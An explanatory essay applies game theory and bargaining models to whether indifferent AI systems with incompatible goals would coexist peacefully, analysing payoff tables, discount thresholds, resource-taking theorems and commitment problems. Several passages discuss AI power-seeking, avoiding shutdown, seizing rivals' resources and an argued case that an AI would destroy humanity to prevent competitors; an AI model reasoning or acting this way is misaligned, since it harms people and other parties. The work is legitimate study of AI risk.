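# Neutral coexistence between AI systems with incompatible goals

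## What neutral coexistence is and when it counts as stable

Neutral coexistence is a lasting state in which indifferent agents with incompatible goals neither attack each other nor cooperate. Suppose one AI system runs factories to make as much steel cable as it can, and another runs factories to make as many ceramic tiles as it can. They draw on the same power grid and build on the same plain. Neither values the other's product or bears the other any ill will. If each keeps to its own part of the plain and continues making its own product, and this lasts, the two are in neutral coexistence.

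Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect AI systems that serve different people to meet routinely. They sort the possible failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete). They have no separate category for two systems that leave each other alone, so that state needs some definitions before anyone can ask whether it would last.

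### Goals, indifference and hostility

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The cable-maker wants cable terminally, and wants electricity only because making cable requires it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls terminal goals "final goals" and argues that more or less any of them could be combined with more or less any level of intelligence. Under this "orthogonality thesis," an artificial mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or about making paperclips. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and doesn't predict which goals developers will produce. But if it is right, two systems could both become very capable and still want different things.

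Two agents' goals are incompatible when resources spent on one goal cannot also serve the other. For example, if one AI system makes tiles and another makes cable, the electricity used to fire a kiln cannot also be used to draw wire. Agents can have incompatible goals without wanting each other to fail. The cable-maker loses nothing when the tile-maker uses clay, because clay is not useful for making cable.

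How much one agent cares about another fits into a single number. Write g₁ for the output of agent 1's own goal, g₂ for the output of agent 2's, and let agent 1's payoff be

U₁ = g₁ + w × g₂

An agent with w = 0 is indifferent to how well the other does. With w below 0 it is hostile, or spiteful, and will give up some of its own output to reduce the other's. With w above 0 it cares about the other. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) uses a more general version in which each agent has a separate weight for each neighbour, so it can be spiteful towards one and neutral towards another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the moral philosopher David Gauthier used the term "non-tuistic" for the preferences of people who take no interest in each other's well-being, which corresponds to w = 0. He assumed such preferences when he tried to derive morality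 from rational self-interest.

The weight w covers only what an agent values for its own sake. An indifferent agent may still watch its neighbour closely and retaliate when attacked, because a reputation for retaliating protects its factories. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton make the same distinction in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They say a spiteful agent has an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences, whereas an agent that punishes for instrumental reasons does not. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, and the paper says researchers still need good tests for spite. It also describes how training could unintentionally push w below zero. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by harming the others. An agent that came to care only about its lead over one rival would be maximising g₁ − g₂, which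 corresponds to w = −1.

An indifferent agent can still do harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of the current mass extinction, which human activity is causing although nobody set out to cause it. "Attack" therefore has to include taking or wrecking what another agent uses, with or without malice. Knowing that an agent bears no grudge doesn't tell us whether it would have reason to do this.

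### What neutral coexistence excludes

Cooperation means acting together for a joint gain, as when the two makers share a power station or trade clay for iron ore. A maker that keeps off its neighbour's land for fear of the consequences is not cooperating in this sense. Game theorists often call any peaceful move "cooperating", which can hide the difference.

Neutral coexistence differs from surrender because each system still uses its own resources for its own goals. If the tile-maker hands over its kilns because the cable-maker would otherwise destroy them, the two don't fight, but the tile-maker can then pursue its goal only as far as the cable-maker permits.

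A pause before an attack is harder to exclude. A cable-maker might ignore its neighbour for ten years while it builds the means to seize the whole plain. During those years, it behaves exactly like one that intends to ignore its neighbour permanently. The two differ in their strategies, meaning what each would do in every situation that might arise, and a record of peaceful conduct reveals only part of a strategy.

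Sources also define "conflict" differently. Hammond and colleagues use it for any outcome among agents with partly shared interests that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines "costly conflict" as an outcome to which every agent involved prefers some alternative. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.) On either definition, two systems that ignore each other when both would gain from working together are in conflict. These definitions are useful for measuring missed opportunities, but less useful for judging whether two systems would leave each other alone, because they put peaceful separation in the same category as war.

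### A game with three actions

A mixed-motive game is one in which the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) places such games between cooperative settings, where all agents receive the same reward, and adversarial ones, where one agent's gain is another's loss. Two indifferent agents with incompatible goals are in a mixed-motive game. Their interests conflict because land under a kiln cannot hold a cable works. But they share at least an interest in dividing the plain rather than ruining it, because fighting destroys things that both could have used.

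Each agent chooses between attacking, ignoring and cooperating, without seeing the other's choice. Both are indifferent, so each agent's payoff is its own output. In each cell, the row agent's payoff comes first.

| | Attack | Ignore | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1, 1 | t, 0 | t, 0 |
| **Ignore** | 0, t | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, t | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |

The letter t stands for what a lone attacker gets. An agent that tries to cooperate with an indifferent one gets 2, because it spent effort on a joint project that never happened.

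An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Take t = 2 and suppose both agents ignore each other and get 3 each. An agent that switched to attacking or cooperating would get 2, so neither switches. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, because an agent that leaves it drops from 4 to 3 by ignoring or to 2 by attacking. So is mutual attack, because an agent that stops fighting alone drops from 1 to 0. These are the only three equilibria in which neither agent picks its action at random, and the payoffs don't determine which one the agents will reach. Clifton thinks it possible but unlikely that rational agents would settle on an inefficient equilibrium when a better one is available.

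If t rises to 5, attacking is the best choice whatever the neighbour does. Compared with the best alternative, it brings 5 instead of 3 against a neighbour that ignores, 5 instead of 4 against one that cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one that attacks. In a single round, both therefore attack and get 1 each.

Mutual ignoring stops being an equilibrium once t exceeds 3, but mutual cooperation remains one until t exceeds 4. Neutrality is more fragile than cooperation in this game because neighbours who ignore each other have no joint gain to lose.

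*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar condition for a human facing an AGI. The human can trust the system or move against it first, and the system can cooperate or turn on the human. Peace is an equilibrium only if Δ, the system's net gain from confrontation, is negative. In the three-action game, the corresponding single-round gain is t − 3, which is −1 when t = 2 and +2 when t = 5. The human in the paper's model has an additional reason to keep the peace, because moving first would mean losing the system's help. Agents that ignore each other lack this reason because neither helps the other.

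Changing w moves these thresholds. Leaving a neighbour in peace is worth 3 + 3w to an agent with weight w, while attacking it is worth t, because the victim's output falls to zero. At t = 2, an agent with w below −1/3 will attack a neighbour that an indifferent agent would leave alone. At t = 5, an agent needs a w of at least 2/3 to have no incentive to attack. Powers and colleagues derive the general rule for the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player always does better by betraying the other. The weight must exceed the betrayer's gain divided by the victim's loss, which here is 2/3. So when the gain from attacking is large, mild goodwill is not enough to prevent it, and indifferent agents need some other reason to hold back.

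### The same game, repeated

The prospect of future rounds can supply that reason. Suppose the two makers play the t = 5 game repeatedly, and each ignores the other until someone attacks, then attacks in every later round. Each maker values a payoff one round away at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round.

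An agent that keeps the peace receives 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

An agent that attacks receives 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Peace is at least as good when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 0.5. For any t above 3, the condition is δ ≥ (t − 3)/(t − 1). The threat of fighting is credible because neither agent gains by stopping alone once fighting has begun. The same calculation for mutual cooperation, which yields 4 a round, gives a threshold of only 0.25.

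A threshold of 0.5 is low. A system that wants as much cable as possible over the next thousand years, and expects its neighbour to be there throughout, has a δ close to 1. A system that expects its operators to replace it next month may have a much lower δ, even if its goal would otherwise make it patient. Hostility raises the threshold to about 0.78 if both agents have w = −0.5, and at w = −1 no δ below 1 is high enough.

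Two limits matter more than the exact figure. Permanent war is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the condition shows that peace can last once it exists, but not that it will come about. The calculation also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. If the cable-maker can destroy the tile-maker in one blow and then earn 3 or more a round from the empty plain, it gets 5 now and loses nothing later, so no discount factor makes peace the better choice. For advanced AI systems, whether the victim would survive probably matters more than how patient the systems are.

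### Three tests of stability

People can mean different things when they call a peace "stable," and a peace may be stable in one sense but not in another.

The **equilibrium condition** is that neither agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the other agent's stays the same. Mutual ignoring meets this condition at t = 2 in a single round, and at t = 5 in the repeated game if δ is at least 0.5. The condition assumes that each agent knows the other's strategy and that neither makes mistakes.

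**Survival of shocks and errors.** Suppose the cable-maker, in a single round with t = 2, thinks its neighbour will attack with probability p and otherwise ignore it. Ignoring is then worth 3(1 − p) on average and attacking 2(1 − p) + p, so ignoring is better only while p is below one half. At t = 2.9 mutual ignoring is still an equilibrium, but attacking becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 9 per cent. For this reason, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* also requires that the system prefer peace and that its overseers be able to see that it does, since they may otherwise strike first. Biologists' notion of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which Powers and colleagues also use, is a related test. It requires an equilibrium to withstand a small proportion of agents who behave differently.

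False alarms do similar damage in the repeated game. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each round that the agents mistake an accident for an attack. With δ = 0.9, neither gains by attacking deliberately, so the peace still passes the deviation test. But under a rule of permanent retaliation, it lasts 100 rounds on average and then never returns. A more forgiving rule, under which both fight for two rounds and then go back to ignoring each other, keeps them at peace about 98 per cent of the time. However, a shorter punishment deters less, so δ must be at least about 0.62. The forgiving rule also works only if the agents can repair the damage.

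**Survival of growth in power.** Neutral coexistence can survive growth in power as long as attack does not become more profitable relative to peace. If every payoff in the table doubles, for example, the thresholds for δ stay the same. Agents with δ = 0.8 can keep ignoring each other until t reaches 11, beyond which the threat of endless war no longer deters attack. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues more broadly that negotiated peace relies on a balance of power. Predators would starve if they hunted their prey to extinction, but the paper considers invasive species a closer analogy for AI, since developers design these systems to do what people already do. This argument about AI and humans applies equally to two AI systems that improve at different speeds.

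Expected growth can end a peace before the growth happens. Suppose both makers know that in round 50 the cable-maker will be strong enough to attack whatever the consequences. In round 49, with t = 5, the tile-maker gains nothing from restraint because war will come in the next round anyway, so it attacks. The cable-maker foresees this in round 48 and attacks first, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Uncertainty about the date can prevent this, as can a reliable promise not to use the new strength. Theories of war address this problem.

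Formal models of resource-seeking, bargaining and arming bear on whether indifferent agents could pass these tests, and so does the history of states with opposed ideologies. More direct observations come from experiments with trained agents and language models, and from deployed software whose rules clash.

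## Whether an indifferent agent would leave another's resources alone

An agent that has a use for another's resources has reason to take them, even without hostility. The AI researcher Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, illustrates this with a drawing of a robot that maximises paperclips punching a robot that maximises staples. Neither hates the other, but each is in the other's way. If indifferent agents would behave like this, neutral coexistence would fail.

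### A model of taking without malice

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turn this argument into a set of theorems. They divide the universe into a finite number of regions. At each time step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for each one. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action there.

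The agent also has a set of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. For example, a cable-maker can't draw wire without power. Each action returns a set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than the set it used, and any resources the agent didn't allocate carry over. Resources can include technology, because an action can require knowing a technique just as it can require fuel.

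The agent's utility is a sum over regions, taken at the final state:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest utility U. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ, the part of U that depends on region i, has the same value in every state of that region. Suppose region 1 is the cable-maker's half of the plain and region 2 is the tile-maker's half. If the cable-maker is indifferent to region 2, U₂ is the same whether that region is full of kilns or rubble, so the cable-maker acts there only to achieve something in region 1.

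Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region in which every action gives back at least the resources put into it and at least one action produces new resources. Their example is a solar panel, which gives back the energy used to build it. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that plan can spare.

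The results then follow quickly.

- **Lemma 1.** Take a plan with only null actions in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and add a compatible cheap lunch there. The new plan is feasible and has exactly the same utility.
- **Theorem 1.** If an optimal plan has a compatible cheap lunch in such a region, some optimal plan includes a non-null action there. Indifference therefore never rules out an intrusion.
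- **Theorem 2.** Let u be the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without drawing on the region. If a cheap lunch in the region supplies the resources for a plan worth more than u, every optimal plan includes a non-null action there.
- **Theorem 3.** The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference that the region's state could make to it.

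"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a string of bits. An agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and turns the bit permanently into a useless X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent wants 1s in its own region, which reads 0000, and is indifferent to its neighbour's, which reads 1010. If it uses only its own bits, it has to burn two of them to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it instead burns all four of its neighbour's bits, it can flip all four of its own. The agent therefore takes the second option, which leaves its neighbour with XXXX.

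Caring a little about the neighbour's region doesn't prevent this. Suppose the agent values each 1 at home at 1 and each 1 next door at k. Changes to the neighbour's region can then affect the agent's utility by at most 4k. By Theorem 3, the agent burns some of that region whenever 4 > 2 + 4k, that is, when k is below one half. An agent with a higher k still interferes, because it wants the region full of 1s and the neighbour may have wanted 1010.

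The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful systems would have no reason to compete with people for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can harvest both the asteroid belt and the Earth. A region is safe only if stripping it uses more resources than it yields. They doubt this is true of the Earth, where each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

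### What the model leaves out

The theorems guarantee less than the Bit Universe suggests. Theorem 2 requires at least one action that brings in resources. That action could be small, and buying clay from the tile-maker would count as much as seizing it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade as long as trade gains it more than force would.

A bigger limitation is that the model has only one agent. The tile-maker appears only as part of the state of region 2, and the theorems do not describe a neighbour that plans and fights back. A raid in which the cable-maker loses half its machines is not a cheap lunch, so the theorems do not cover it. The agent can lose only the resources it sent into region 2. Events there cannot damage region 1, so the tile-maker cannot answer a raid by wrecking the cable works. The set-up therefore excludes the retaliation that kept the peace in the repeated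 game of the previous section. Outcomes are also certain, so the agent never has to weigh a likely gain against a small chance of ruin.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge part of this. Their model accounts for other agents only by assuming that the agent being modeled can predict the results of its actions in a region, whoever lives there.

The model shows that an indifferent agent will take another agent's resources if it gains more from having them than it loses by taking them. This condition will usually hold when the other agent cannot resist. If the other agent can resist, the outcome depends on how much the taker would lose, and the model does not explain what determines that loss.

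### What power-seeking theorems do not show

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the model on other grounds. He asks whether results of this kind support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money, for example, would help him with many of his own aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he finds that the theorems don't establish it.

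Thorstad accepts Theorems 1 and 2 but finds them unsurprising, remarking that he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Theorem 3 shows that an agent will make trade-offs between regions, as most decision-makers do and often should, but not that the trade-offs will be ruinous for anyone. Thorstad adds that designers choose each region's weight and could give the human region a high one. They could also cap the agent's utility, make the agent risk-averse, or forbid certain acts outright.

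These objections concern AI and people, and some apply better than others to two AI systems. A developer has strong reasons to make a cable-making system care about people, but hardly any to make it care how many tiles a competitor's system makes. It is therefore natural to assume that two such systems will be indifferent to each other, even if it is pessimistic to assume that AI will be indifferent to humanity. When both agents are AI systems, Thorstad's coffee bean example supports Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument.

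His remedies carry over better. An agent can give no weight to its neighbour's success and still follow a rule against seizing what others hold, because the rule concerns its own conduct. A utility function defined only over final states can't express such a rule, so the theorems don't apply to an agent that follows one. Neither side's mathematics settles whether developers could train an agent to keep such a rule despite large temptations.

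Later theorems do not use the regions. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that keeping more options open tends to give an agent more power, where power means how well it could expect to do, averaged over the goals it might have. "Tends" means that if the rewards are shuffled among the possible states in every way, the result holds in at least half of the cases where the two options differ. Shutdown leaves the agent only one state to be in, so most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

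For two neighbours, the conjecture matters more than the theorem, and Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorem does little to support it. An agent acts on the goals it has, and what it would do under shuffled goals is weak evidence of what it will do under those. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, but then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what agents will choose.

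### Power when the goals are unknown

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He models an agent moving through a decision tree and measures its power at any point by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it could still bring about. In this model, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a branch that offers every lottery another branch offers and some more. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the branch with the larger set, and would accept some loss or risk to do so.

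Most real choices give an agent some options and take away others, and the results don't cover these cases. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless gets an expected value of 1 from the first branch and 4/5 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and two worthless gets 1/2 and 3/5, so it chooses the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

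He concludes that the attraction of power is most predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. It may predict relatively little in a world with many strong parties, where seeking power is dangerous and closes off other options. The argument from resource-seeking against neutral coexistence is therefore strongest when one system could win outright and weakest when the systems are evenly matched.

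Tarsney leaves open how far seeking power means taking it from others. If each friend in a group would accept anyone's choice of pizza, they all have complete power over the order at once. Agents that want different things and will not defer can't all have complete power, so he thinks power among them must be at least partly competitive. Simulations offer some support. Harris reports in *Summary of the sequence* that agents whose final goals did not compete still tended to compete over useful positions. In one run, a "human" and an "AI" with unrelated goals moved around a three-by-three grid. Positions valuable to one were on average bad for the other, with a correlation of about −0.5, even though the two could share a square and neither could block the other. However, the human agent had learned its behaviour before the AI arrived and could not adapt to it. Like the tile-maker in region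 2, it had no way to penalize competition.

### Rivals in nature

Many creatures with conflicting interests leave each other alone. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest on AI risk, Brennan-Marquez argues from such cases that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because both species benefit, as the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the herd. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other and mostly keep apart. People pay no attention to plankton. He sees no reason for AI to break the pattern, because greater ability makes it easier to avoid a rival as well as to destroy one.

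Few of these examples fit two AI systems competing for the same plain. Plankton and jellyfish are far less powerful than people, and they survive largely because they hold little that people want. Weaker species that do occupy something useful have fared worse. Brennan-Marquez himself mentions that human indifference has harmed rainforest plants and animals, and accepts that AI could do the same to us. The monkeys and wolves are closer in strength, but they cooperate because they have something to offer each other. Counting pairs of species also inflates the number of peaceful cases, since most pairs never want the same thing. He does not say how often rivals leave each other alone when both need the same resource and one could take it, which is the relevant figure.

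His best examples are rival criminal gangs and rival large companies, which compete for the same markets, have comparable strength, and seldom try to wipe each other out. He attributes this to the target of an attack adapting and hitting back, so that each further step towards destroying it takes more resources than the last. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model lacks this effect. But courts also restrain companies, and he describes relations between gangs as often violent, with only short periods of calm. He counts that as an equilibrium because neither side is destroyed, but it is not neutral coexistence, since the attacks continue.

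### Agents that have enough

Once taking is costly, much depends on how an agent values additional resources. Suppose an agent holds 100 units and its rival 10. An attack succeeds with probability 0.95 and nets the agent 5 units, because the fighting destroys the rest. If it fails, the agent loses 50. An agent that values every unit equally expects to gain

0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.25

and attacks. Now take an agent with a satiable goal, one that gains nothing from resources beyond some amount, and let that amount be 80 units. Victory is worth nothing to it, while defeat leaves it with 50 units, 30 short of what it needs. It expects to lose 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and it stays at home. Both agents are completely indifferent to the rival.

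| How the agent values its units | Expected change from attacking | Attacks if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | +2.25 | 90.9% |
| By their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same | +0.012 | 93.4% |
| Equally up to 80, then nothing | −1.5 | never |
| Equally up to 80, then 0.01 per unit | −1.46 | 99.8% |

The logarithmic agent still attacks, even though it values each extra unit of resources less than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training systems to have diminishing value for resources, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. People could then pay a misaligned system modestly not to rebel. Forethought, the research group that published the proposal, notes that this would not work on a system almost certain to succeed. Neutral neighbours don't pay each other, so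 only the risk of losing what it already has could deter the logarithmic agent, and that risk is too small when an attack has a 95 per cent chance of success.

It is uncertain whether advanced AI would have goals that can be fully satisfied. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt it in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a person needs only so much oxygen but may want to keep improving the world without limit, so the two desires together can never be fully satisfied. An AI with many goals would have a use for everything if even one of those goals had no limit.

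This is correct about what an agent can use, but the last row of the table shows that it doesn't settle what the agent will risk. An agent that values each unit above 80 at 0.01 always wants more, yet it attacks only if its chance of success is better than 99.8 per cent, because defeat would endanger the part of its goal that it cares about most. If its chance of success is 95 per cent, it attacks only if each unit above 80 is worth more than 0.4. A small insatiable desire is therefore enough to doom a defenceless neighbour, but it is much less dangerous to one that can fight back.

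A satiable goal also protects the neighbour only if the agent already has enough. An agent that needs 80 units and holds 60 stands to gain or lose the same from this attack as the first agent, so it attacks too. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such preferences to hunger, which is harmless when people can eat but would lead most of them to lie or steal if they had no other way to get food.

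### Taking resources for safety

Even an agent that has enough resources may attack to protect them. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would find it easier to destroy humanity than to watch it closely enough to stop people building a competing system. The same reasoning applies to a rival AI. Suppose the satisfied agent in the example believes that if it leaves its rival alone, it will one day lose 50 units to it with probability q, and that a fight now would settle the matter for good. Its expected loss is then 30q if it waits and 1.5 if it attacks, so it attacks once q exceeds 5 per cent.

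It has another option, however. Its goal needs only 80 of its 100 units, so it can spend the other 20 on defence without giving up any output. That leaves it no cushion, and a loss of 50 would now hurt its goal by the full amount, so the defences have to bring the risk below 3 per cent to be better than attacking. An agent that values every unit equally has no spare units and pays for all its defences out of its goal. (Whether two agents that both arm in this way would stay at peace is a question for models of deterrence.)

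One commenter replying under *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. This estimate depends on an enormous gap in power. Two systems of similar strength would need a much larger share of their resources to guard against each other, but attacking would also be much more dangerous.

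However, an agent that needs only limited resources for its goal may want unlimited resources to protect what it has. If it wants to be as sure as possible that its 80 units will last, more resources can always reduce the remaining risk a little. Setting a threshold of "good enough" may not solve this, because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn, an agent could meet the threshold by building a second, powerful agent that does maximise.

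Attacking is still a wasteful way to get resources. In the original example, the agent that values every unit equally expects to gain 2.25 units by fighting, while the rival expects to keep at most half a unit of its 10. If the rival handed over 3 units as tribute, both would do better than in a war. But the rival would have to believe that the stronger agent wouldn't come back for the other 7.

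## How bargaining models explain peace and war

The 3 units of tribute illustrate a general result about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is wasteful and both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division it produces. An explanation of war between rational opponents therefore has to identify what kept them from agreeing. His answer applies to AI systems more easily than most theories of war do, because it doesn't rely on national pride or reckless leaders.

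### The bargaining range

Call the cable-maker A and the tile-maker B, and let the whole plain be worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole plain with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. Fighting uses up resources worth a to A and b to B. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

A peaceful division gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers it to war when x > p − a. B prefers it when 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which is the same as x < p + b. Both therefore prefer peace at every share between

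p − a and p + b.

When A and B dispute a good worth 1, the bargaining range for A's share runs from p − a to p + b, where p is A's probability of winning a war and a and b are the losses A and B would suffer from fighting, whoever wins. Its width is a + b, so it exists whenever fighting causes any loss. With p = 0.6 and losses of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

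The derivation holds whatever each side wants the land for, and it holds even if neither cares about the other. Incompatible goals therefore can't explain a war by themselves. Fearon makes the same point against the common view that rival states can reach a deadlock in which no agreement suits both.

Hostility does narrow the bargaining range. If each side gives the other's payoff a weight w, as in the first section, the range runs from p − (a + wb)/(1 − w) to p + (b + wa)/(1 − w). At w = −0.5 it runs from about 0.57 to 0.63, a third of its width at w = 0. At w = −1 it disappears, because each side's pleasure in the other's losses fully offsets its own losses.

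The result rests on three assumptions. A must have one true probability of winning, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side can like gambling, so each must value half the plain for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And the plain must be divisible. Each side's loss from fighting is measured relative to the stakes, so if A has a satiable goal that is nearly met, the value of a is high even for a war that would do little damage, and the range is wide.

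Two neighbours can stay at peace without negotiating if their existing border already falls within the bargaining range. If the border gives A 0.6 of the land, neither gains by attacking and they can ignore each other. If it gives A only 0.4, A would rather fight, and the peace lasts only if B gives up some land.

Even inside the range, the model rules out war more firmly than encroachment. Suppose A can move the border, B can only accept or fight, and each knows the other's costs of war. A then moves the border from 0.6 to 0.7, the furthest B will accept without fighting. They don't fight, but A has taken land because B feared a war, which falls short of neutral coexistence. B could prevent this only if A believed B would fight over a smaller loss, perhaps to protect its reputation.

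Clifton builds on Fearon's work to classify the ways rational agents could still end up fighting. They may hold private information that they don't disclose, or be unable to commit to a settlement. The prize may be indivisible, with no way to draw lots for it. Or the agents may fail to coordinate, most plausibly because they have made incompatible commitments. Clifton argues that, apart from some implausible cases, this list is complete. The argument uses a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues. If agents know everything relevant, can draw lots together, and can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, then any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium involves fighting, at least one of those conditions must be missing.

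### Secrets and bluffs

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war can vanish if both are optimistic about winning. With costs of 0.1 each, this happens when A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than 0.2. If A puts its chance at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.3, A demands at least 0.5 of what is in dispute and B will concede at most 0.4. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so a gap must come from evidence that only one side has, such as knowledge of a secret weapon.

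War can also break out when the two sides agree about A's chance. Suppose both know that p = 0.6, but A doesn't know how much war would cost B. It thinks B's cost is 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4. A demand for 0.7 is safe, because B would accept it in either case. A demand for 0.9 succeeds only if B's cost is high, and leads to war otherwise. It is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

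to A, which is more than 0.7. A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

A could ask B how much a war would harm it, but B would say "very little" whether or not that was true. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, announcements that B can make without giving anything up don't affect the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. B is more convincing if it does something a weaker party would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising an army, but mobilising can itself cause a war.

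In the crisis of July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders gave this little weight because they knew Russia had reason to say it whether or not it would fight. The German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

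Secrets about strength can be even harder to share. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had better intelligence and a plan built on it. Explaining the plan might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but it would also have helped Russia counter it. An AI system that had found a way into its neighbour's control software would face a similar problem, since proving this would show the neighbour what to repair.

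Private information makes war possible, but rivals nearly always keep secrets from each other and mostly stay at peace. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The model can therefore identify what would raise the risk of war between two AI systems, but it can't give a probability without further evidence about their estimates and what each would lose by fighting.

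Explaining war by secrecy alone also has a problem. In these models, if B knew exactly how much A required, B would concede it rather than fight, however much it was. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that many wars don't look like this. Fighters in long civil wars usually learn each other's strength within a few years, yet carry on. During 1939, Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted, which made it more willing to fight. Two AI systems that could read each other perfectly might still go to war if neither could rely on what the other would do later.

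### When one side is about to grow stronger

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them would have reason to break it later. Powell's main case is an expected shift in power, which also undid the repeated game in the first section. Suppose two systems, A and B, both want a power station that yields 1 unit per period, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. The station's present and future output is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. War costs each side 1 unit and permanently decides who owns the station. A would win today with probability 0.6, so war today is worth 5 to A and 3 to B. But B is about to install better hardware, after which A's chance of winning will be q.

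To prevent an attack today, B must offer A something worth at least 5. It can hand over the whole of today's output, which is worth 1. The rest has to come from promises about tomorrow, when B will be able to get 10(1 − q) − 1 by fighting. B won't then accept less than that, so the most it can credibly promise A is

10 − [10(1 − q) − 1] = 10q + 1.

Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9(10q + 1) = 9q + 1.9 to A. When q is below about 0.34, this is less than 5, so A attacks today, even though both sides know all the numbers and would prefer a fixed division.

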